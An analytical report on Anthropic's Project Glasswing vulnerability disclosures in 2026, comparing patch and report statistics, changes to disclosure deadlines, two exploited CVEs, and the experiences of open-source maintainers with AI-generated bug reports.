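Anthropic overwrites its dashboard with each update, so the earlier figures below come from copies of it and from Garrity, who recorded some of the totals in September. The true positive rate he quoted matches the one on the 26 August dashboard.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
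| Reported after a firm's review | 467 | Not recorded | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | Not recorded | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | About 2,300, judging by the ledger | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | Not recorded | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6.1% | About 18% | 12.4% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

The May column covers only Mythos Preview, while the November column also includes other Claude models. Anthropic does not break down the November totals by model, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the 629 patches fix flaws that Mythos Preview found.

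The two percentages measure different delays. The share of candidates patched depends mostly on how fast Anthropic checks and reports its findings, because maintainers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. The share of reports patched depends more on the maintainers. That share fell between September and November because the number of reports more than doubled while the number of patches rose by only half, and many of the reports were recent.

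The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged also fell, from 91% in May to 71% in November. That could be another effect of so many reports being recent, or maintainers may have had more reports than they could read.

The advisory counts from May and November are hard to compare. In May, Anthropic showed 88 advisories, covering only patched flaws. By November it showed 733, made up of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories. The November total exceeds the number of patches because it includes unpatched flaws and counts a flaw twice if it has both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory.

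These totals exclude the flaws Project Glasswing's partners found in their own products. In October, Anthropic said the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). It based the figure on a survey of some of the partners and expected the true effect to be at least five times higher. No public ledger covers these flaws, so outsiders cannot track how many the partners have fixed.

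### 629 patched or 217 fixed

Anthropic's dashboard and its ledger have given different numbers of repairs since the ledger first appeared:

| 2026 | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to early June | 97 | 27 | 70 |
| Early September | 421 | 202 | 219 |
| 2 November | 629 | 217 | 412 |

In November, VulnCheck compared the ledger figure with all 37,966 candidates. The press then took it up. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) accurately wrote in a subheading that only 217 flaws were "publicly fixed", but then described 217 simply as the number fixed. The article also called 5,276 ledger entries validated, although Anthropic had sent maintainers most of the flaws it had reported by then without having a firm check them.

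According to the breakdown in that article, the ledger had 4,866 entries marked "disclosed" and 217 marked "fixed". Their total of 5,083 is nearly the same as the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by its dashboard's count, which includes flaws that maintainers have since patched. The other 412 patched flaws are therefore almost certainly in the ledger too, marked "disclosed" rather than "fixed".

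A possible explanation is that Anthropic does not label a flaw as fixed until its disclosure window closes. This would fit the purpose of the 45-day wait, which is to give users time to update. It is also compatible with Anthropic's description of the ledger, which states that an entry shows a status once the report has gone out but does not specify when that status changes to "fixed".

This rule can't be the whole explanation. Maintainers had patched 421 flaws by early September at the latest, so the 45-day wait for all of them should have ended by late October. If Anthropic had then updated each entry, the ledger of 2 November would have listed about 421 fixed flaws, or somewhat fewer if some were duplicates, instead of the 217 it did list.

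Anthropic may have extended the wait for many flaws, as its policy allows, or it may have fallen behind in updating the ledger. Garrity also noticed an apparent software bug that inflated the ledger's count of "disclosed" findings. Anthropic has not explained the difference, and the public evidence doesn't establish the cause.

The better figure for how many flaws maintainers have patched is 629. VulnCheck's list of 442 CVE records is another sign that 217 is too low, although it includes some flaws from outside Anthropic's open-source programme. But outsiders can't check most of the 629, whereas anyone can look up the 217. Anthropic sometimes finds unannounced patches by having Claude search for them, and a mistaken match would count a patch that was never made.

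### Duplicates, withdrawals and earlier fixes

The November ledger had 7,349 entries, of which Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. VulnCheck also reports 1,670 duplicates in one place, but only 1,654 fits the other categories and the total.

Almost all of the duplicates appeared in the ledger after early September, when it listed two. Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate if it proved to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If somebody else already knew about the bug, Anthropic lists it as "withdrawn" instead. The duplicates are therefore not evidence for an earlier warning that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the bug. Garrity saw them as confirmation of that warning, which is sensible even without their support.

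Many of the duplicates were reports that Anthropic had already sent, so some maintainers had received the same bug more than once. In early October, Anthropic wrote that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who had asked for everything. A month later, the dashboard's total for direct reports was 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The 37,966 candidates may also include duplicates. If they do so at the same rate as the ledger, about 29,400 are distinct.

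Withdrawals grew from 245 to 419 between September and November, but some of those are only edited entries.

Maintainers had patched some flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is the best evidence that its work overlapped with other people's. Garrity counted 18 such flaws by September, when the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed. The Temporal Server flaw was one example, and the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had already helped to fix was a similar case.

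Reviewers are supposed to check for an existing fix before they write to a maintainer. In these cases they may have missed the patch, or it may have come out after they checked but before they sent the report. Such reports take up maintainers' time without making any software safer.

### Why there were so few patches

Anthropic gave three reasons why it had counted only 97 patched flaws as of May. Most reports were still within the 90-day window. Some maintainers fixed bugs without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. The model was also adding work to an already overloaded system.

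Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on 8 June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic's argument about the 90-day limit was still a reasonable answer at that point, since by Garrity's count only ten unpublished findings had passed it.

The argument has weakened with time. By 20 August, every flaw Anthropic had reported by 22 May had been reported at least 90 days earlier. Even if all 629 patches in the November total belonged to those 1,596 reports, about three in five would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The share could be lower if many of the 1,596 were duplicates, or higher because some of the patches must have been for newer reports.

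In May, Anthropic also wrote that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include bugs that had already been patched, which were 75 of the 530 severe ones reported by then, so it leaves out the slower cases.

Maintainers seem to have prioritized the severe bugs. By 22 May, they had patched 14% of the reported high- and critical-severity flaws, compared with about 2% of the rest. A low overall patch rate is less worrying if the unpatched flaws are mostly minor, but Anthropic hasn't published the same comparison for November.

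Garrity's criticism in November was harsher than Schneier's. He wrote that in two months Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and "fixed just 15 more", and called the result a "staggering failure". The 15 is the increase in the ledger, from 202 to 217. By Anthropic's count on the dashboard, patches rose by 208 over the same period, or about three a day, roughly the same rate as between May and September. Maintainers write most of the fixes, so Anthropic controls only part of the process.

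The backlog strengthens the criticism. Anthropic added about ten candidates for each new patch from May to September, and 57 for each new patch from September to November.

Part of this backlog builds up before any maintainer is involved. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 through that route. The difference was about 4,100, up from about 1,260 in May. Some of these unreported findings are duplicates or bugs that somebody had already fixed, which don't need reporting. But Anthropic acknowledges that it also has "many additional bugs" that it knows are real and has not reported because of limited capacity.

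In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. It didn't say how serious the flaws were.

VulnCheck and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it benefits if customers conclude that they can learn little from a large count of vulnerabilities. Anthropic sells the models that find the vulnerabilities. Garrity's list of CVE records is public, so others can check it. He agrees that AI is effective at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's questions about VulnCheck's analysis when the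 magazine published its article.

### Shorter deadlines from January 2027

On 16 November, a week after VulnCheck's analysis, Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers much less time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the changes:

| | Reports before 1 January 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
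| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait between a patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Time before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Target if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

The old deadlines assumed that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug in the meantime. Anthropic believes that neither assumption still holds, because models can help write patches and a bug that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. The company said it was seeing more of these repeat discoveries but gave no rate.

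Whether the change is wise depends heavily on that rate. Publishing an unpatched flaw creates a new danger if attackers are unlikely to find it themselves, but if they will probably find it within weeks, secrecy mainly keeps users from protecting themselves. Maintainers fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which shows that some overlap exists, but those 18 are too few and too unlike a random sample to show how common it is.

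Google's Project Zero reached a similar conclusion three days earlier. It had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 more to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Project Zero is moving more gradually than Anthropic. Its disclosure deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026) in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

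The two organisations seem to disagree about what should happen after a patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full details. Silvanovich thinks such a wait is no longer meaningful, because attackers can work out the bug from the patch almost at once, and that it gives users "a false sense of secrecy". The FreeBSD case supports that view, since Calif had an exploit three days after the patch. A wait may still slow less capable attackers.

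Anthropic will agree on a separate, slower timetable for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The 14-day extension also remains available. Since Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating when the two disagree, a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high would presumably get 15 more days.

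The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow. Direct reports made up 63% of the November total, and many of them were unverified. If that pattern continues, the new deadlines may cover only a minority of Anthropic's reports.

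In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still keeping some high- and critical-severity flaws secret after their 90 days had run out. It did not say how many, or whether any medium- or low-severity flaws had also passed the deadline. It was giving the maintainers another 30 days, until about 16 December if it told them on the day of the announcement, and would then publish the reports. A 30-day deadline puts little pressure on anyone if the finder lets it pass, so how Anthropic handles these reports will be an early test of the new policy.

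### Two flaws that attackers used

By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited 442 CVE records to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them. In early October, it had credited 300 and knew of attacks using two.

The flaw that caused the most visible damage was CVE-2026-26980 in Ghost, a program for running websites. It let someone without an account read a site's database. OSV's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026), dated 20 February, lists versions 3.24.0 to 6.19.0 as affected and 6.19.1 as fixed. Three months later, attackers were using the flaw to insert malicious scripts into websites. ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) reported that researchers had identified more than 700 affected domains, including those of universities and media companies.

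Mythos Preview probably didn't find the Ghost flaw. The CVE record came out four days before Anthropic first made the model available for general internal use, and Anthropic's dashboard covers findings by several Claude models going back to November 2025. A few researchers could have had Mythos Preview earlier, but an older Claude model more likely found the flaw.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-61500, was in Rejetto HFS, a program for sharing files over the web. *Exploitation Hits Rejetto HFS Vulnerability Discovered by AI* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it let an outsider gain administrator access and then run commands on the server. The flaw affects versions 3.0.0 to 3.2.0, and eSecurity Planet's *Rejetto HFS CVE-2026-61500 Under Active Exploitation* (2026) advises administrators to install 3.2.1 or later.

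The security company Horizon3.ai used Claude Mythos to find CVE-2026-61500 in Rejetto HFS, and VulnCheck saw attacks on it from 1 October (三村, 2026, *Horizon3、Claude Mythosを使いRejetto HFSの重大な脆弱性 CVE-2026-61500を発見*). VulnCheck's 442 records therefore include flaws that other organisations found with Anthropic's models. If an older model found the Ghost flaw, VulnCheck knew of no attack using a flaw that Anthropic itself had found with Mythos Preview.

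Public lists of exploited vulnerabilities can lag well behind the attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the Rejetto flaw to its list on 30 November, two months after VulnCheck saw the first attacks. KBY Technologies' *Rejetto HFS CVE-2026-61500 on CISA KEV* gives 3 December as the deadline for federal agencies to deal with the flaw.

### Is two out of 442 a low number?

Attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws, or 0.45%. Whether that is low depends on the rate for all CVE records published in 2026. VulnCheck counted 93,450 of those records but did not say in its analysis how many had been exploited. At a rate of 0.45%, the number would be about 420. If VulnCheck's list contains many more 2026 records than that, attackers have exploited the flaws Anthropic disclosed at a lower rate than average.

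Even then, two cases are too few for a firm comparison. At the usual 95% confidence level, two out of 442 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.05% and 1.6%. If attackers used 1% of all new CVEs, a sample of 442 would include four or five such cases on average, but it would include two or fewer by chance almost one time in five.

A fair comparison would also have to match the flaws by age, severity and type of software. VulnCheck added nearly a third of the 442 records to its list after early October, so attackers had had only weeks to use them. The comparison would also need to account for how vendors assign CVE numbers, since Mozilla put hundreds of Firefox bugs into three records.

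Garrity treats the low rate as a reason to doubt that the flaws are useful to attackers. The Hacker News concluded more cautiously that not every flaw AI finds is necessarily exploitable. Both could be right, but the rate would also be low if the flaws were dangerous and users had updated in time, which is the aim of coordinated disclosure. Other possible explanations are that attackers had easier targets or were using the flaws undetected.

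Testing these explanations requires different evidence. Researchers could test a sample of the 442 flaws to see how many allow a serious attack, as Carlini did with the FreeBSD flaw. Vendors could publish how quickly users install each fix. The Ghost attacks show that a patch and a public CVE record are not enough if website owners do not update for three months.

The rate also leaves out most of the flaws Anthropic has reported. A flaw normally appears in the public CVE list only after the maintainer has a fix, and the large majority of the 5,087 reported flaws had no known patch in November. If an attacker independently found and used one of these unpatched flaws, investigators might never connect the attack to Anthropic's secret report, and the flaw would not be among the 442.

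## What the reports meant for open-source maintainers

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation thought Anthropic's reports were as good as those from human researchers, while curl's developers decided that most of the ones they received did not describe vulnerabilities. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Since October 2026, projects have been able to request findings that no person has reviewed, if they do the checking themselves.

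### What a maintainer does with a report

The maintainer first has to reproduce the problem, usually by building the affected version of the software and running the reporter's test on it. The maintainer must then judge whether the bug crosses a security boundary by giving somebody an ability they should not have. A bug that makes a picture viewer crash on an image sent by a stranger probably does, but a crash caused by a programmer giving a function a value that its manual forbids is normally the programmer's own mistake.

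A fix has to work for everyone who uses the software. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, noted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that curl runs on more than 110 operating systems and 28 kinds of processor. Many projects also have to adapt each fix to older versions they still support, as FreeBSD did for four versions of its system.

Maintainers keep the details of a vulnerability private until they release the fix. They choose a release date and write an advisory that tells users which versions are affected and how serious the problem is. A single serious flaw can change that date. In October, Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had brought its next release forward by a few weeks after a report of one significant flaw. The project had 21 less serious vulnerabilities to fix in the same release.

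In its May update, Anthropic acknowledged that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. The high- and critical-severity flaws that had been patched took two weeks to fix on average. Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity to report.

By November, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each, but the work appears to have been spread very unevenly. Of the about 95 public CVE records Anthropic lists on its dashboard, 37 belong to three projects: wolfSSL (13), the remote-desktop program FreeRDP (12) and the office suite LibreOffice (12). Some projects publish CVE records more readily than others, so these counts are only a rough guide to maintainers' workload.

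### curl's first scan with Mythos

Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation, whose security project Alpha-Omega handled the arrangements. Stenberg accepted the offer and signed a contract, but he waited weeks and never got access. Someone who already had the model offered to scan curl for him, and he received the report on 6 May.

The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg found the word amusing because the label came from the model alone. After several hours, curl's security team confirmed one of the five and rated it low in severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes.

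None of the five was a memory-safety flaw, so a tool such as AddressSanitizer could not have shown whether they were vulnerabilities. The team had to decide what curl guarantees its users, which takes knowledge of the project more than skill at finding errors. The report also described bugs that the model did not class as vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted about 20 bugs in all, clearly explained and with hardly any false alarms.

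Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools, mainly from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVE records over the previous eight to ten months. As Stenberg partly acknowledged, this comparison puts Mythos at a disadvantage because the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs.

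The scan's method may also have limited what the model found. According to the report, the model read the source files and then rechecked each finding against them. In Anthropic's own searches, it could also run the program to test its ideas. One scan of one unusually well-tested project is weak evidence of the model's general ability, and Stenberg acknowledged that the model might do much better on other code.

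SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a later curl release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, and attributes their discovery to a community effort after the Mythos scan. The oldest had been in the code for 25 years, so by that account the scan had missed it. The 18 fixes set a record for a single curl release, which the October release then broke.

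Stenberg was sceptical about Mythos, but he considers AI tools in general much better than older code analysers at finding security flaws. He warned that projects that don't use these tools are leaving flaws for attackers to find.

### Better reports, more work

For several years, maintainers' main complaint about AI was "slop", or plausible reports of problems that do not exist. These reports contributed to curl's decision to close its bug bounty, which had paid people for finding flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, called what came next "high quality chaos" and dated it to around March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kroah-Hartman noticed a similar change in Linux kernel reports around the same time.

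Anthropic credits better models. It says language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

A better report is easier to act on, but it can leave a maintainer with more work. A maintainer can close an obviously false report within minutes, but a correct one may need a patch, a release and an advisory. Twenty correct reports may take up all the time a volunteer has for the project that month.

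### OpenSSL and Apache

Arapov had a much better experience than Stenberg. He recalled that AI reports from about 18 months earlier were "appalling". He said the reports Anthropic sent OpenSSL, including raw model output, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

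His view and Stenberg's are compatible. An exploit shows that an attack works, which answers most questions about a memory error in a cryptography library. An exploit is less useful when the dispute is about whether the program was meant to prevent the behaviour, as with curl's three false alarms.

At the Apache Software Foundation, which is home to many open-source projects, staff and volunteers ran the search themselves. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how its security and tooling teams used the newer Claude Mythos 5 to scan 230 repositories in three days in August. The projects had prepared for the scans, and the teams reported the findings through the foundation's official disclosure channel.

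That arrangement puts people who know the projects between the model and the maintainers. A small project outside any foundation has nobody in that role. The maintainers of each Apache project still have to fix their own code, and they were doing so when the teams published their account.

### From reviewed to unreviewed reports

Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic aims to send maintainers human-reviewed reports at a pace they can handle, with a suggested fix where possible. If Anthropic reports a finding directly, the maintainer also has to do the checking that an outside firm would otherwise have done.

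Direct reports were already the majority in May, but according to Anthropic, the model rated only 175 of the 1,129 (16%) high or critical. Subtracting these from the 530 serious flaws reported by then leaves about 355 among the 467 reviewed reports, or 76%. Reviewers were therefore spending their time mainly on dangerous flaws, while maintainers who asked for everything received many lesser ones.

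At the launch in April, Carlini and colleagues promised to announce any relaxation of human review before it took effect. Anthropic's record on this promise is mixed. It could fairly argue that the direct reports in May kept the promise, because those maintainers had chosen to receive them. But by November, Anthropic gave a maintainer's request as only one of its reasons for reporting directly, and warned that direct reports might contain false positives. Anthropic does not mention this wider use in its list of changes between dashboard updates.

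### The OSS Scanner

On 8 October, Anthropic launched the OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a project the model's findings without human review. Anthropic said it skipped the review because people could not check findings fast enough. The service fits the April promise better than the other direct reports do, because Anthropic described it publicly and only projects that enroll receive findings from it.

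A project's core maintainers apply through GitHub. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* guide says the company will accept established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security, and will judge each case by factors such as how many people use the software and whether attackers can reach it remotely. New projects and copies of existing ones usually don't qualify.

An accepted project gets an initial scan and a bundle of reports by email. Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones that earlier scans missed. The reports include steps to reproduce each problem and sometimes a patch. Maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how the project rates severity. These details could prevent some of the mistakes curl's team found in May by giving the model more information about what the project considers a vulnerability.

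Unreviewed findings have no mandatory 90-day deadline. If Anthropic later confirms one through its standard process, a deadline may start when it tells the maintainers. Projects can also pause the reports or go back to receiving only those sent under the standard process.

Before the launch, penetration testers (people who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses) checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. The findings came from 48 projects:

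| Testers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure | 85 | 88% |
| Real, but a duplicate of a known issue or another finding | 11 | 11% |
| Invalid | 1 | 1% |

This is a good result, but the testers did not maintain the software, and Anthropic warned that reports can exaggerate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong.

VulnCheck objected that the scanner shifts the work of validation to maintainers. It does, but only to those who volunteer, and they can judge what matters in their own software better than an outside firm can. A stronger objection is that the scanner does little for the projects with the worst backlogs, since Anthropic recommends it only for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. More findings won't help the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down, because they need more people to write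 fixes.

### curl's results with the OSS Scanner

curl also received reports from the OSS Scanner. On 9 November, VulnCheck counted 34 published reports, of which curl's developers had assessed 25:

| Verdict of curl's developers | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, by 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 6 |
| Not a vulnerability | 4 | 19 |
| Awaiting assessment | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 34 |

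All six vulnerabilities from the OSS Scanner were low severity, like the one from May. The developers had confirmed 24% of the scanner reports they had assessed. Nine of the 34 reports were still waiting to be assessed, so the final share could be anywhere from 18% to 44%.

VulnCheck thought curl's rejections cast doubt on Anthropic's true positive rate. How much doubt they cast depends on how many of the 19 rejected reports were wrong, because a rejected report can still describe a real bug, as one did in May. Some of these bugs would count as true positives under Anthropic's definition.

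For curl's security team, the share of confirmed vulnerabilities matters more. A project can fix an ordinary bug in public whenever it likes, while a suspected vulnerability requires private discussion and prompt attention. If each report took two hours to assess, the 25 assessed reports would have taken 50 hours, more than a working week for one person. The team would have spent over eight hours per confirmed vulnerability before anyone started on a fix. Any ordinary bugs found in that time would also be useful, but few projects would treat them as urgent.

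curl's result differs greatly from the testers' 88%. The testers looked only at findings of high or critical severity, and they applied Anthropic's criteria instead of each project's own. curl is also an unusually hard target, because its developers and several other AI tools had already removed hundreds of bugs. Neither figure is a reliable guide to what a typical project would receive.

### Money, credits and patches

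Besides the reports, Anthropic offered maintainers other help. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and, in April, promised up to $100 million in model credits to all the participants in Project Glasswing. In May it announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process and triage bug reports. It also has a programme for maintainers and contributors, Claude for Open Source, and promised to scan any open-source package it starts using.

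In August, Anthropic added the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in Claude credits. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the fund is for organisations that fix flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching, or try to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants and had not yet named the recipients. It also said it had supported Akrites and Gold Eagle, two coordinated efforts to fix vulnerabilities.

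A project can use Claude credits to search its code or draft a patch, but not to pay someone to check the results. The $4 million was in cash and could pay for people's time. Divided equally among the 680 projects that had received reports by November, it would come to less than $6,000 each, which would not pay a professional programmer for long. But Anthropic gave the money to organisations and did not say in its August announcement how much of it had reached individual maintainers.

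Suggested patches save maintainers time only if they are good enough to use. FFmpeg's developers welcomed the ones they received. In the Linux kernel, Zijlstra wrote his own fix for the futex flaw instead of using the model's. Stenberg observed that AI tools can often suggest a patch for a problem they find, but that the patch is usually incomplete. An incomplete patch can still help a maintainer understand the bug, but someone has to notice what is missing.

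The best-documented case of help reaching a maintainer is curl. Stenberg signed up for access to the model but never received it. He was content with the scan he got instead and thanked Anthropic and Alpha-Omega for it. He doubted he would have had much time to experiment with the model anyway.
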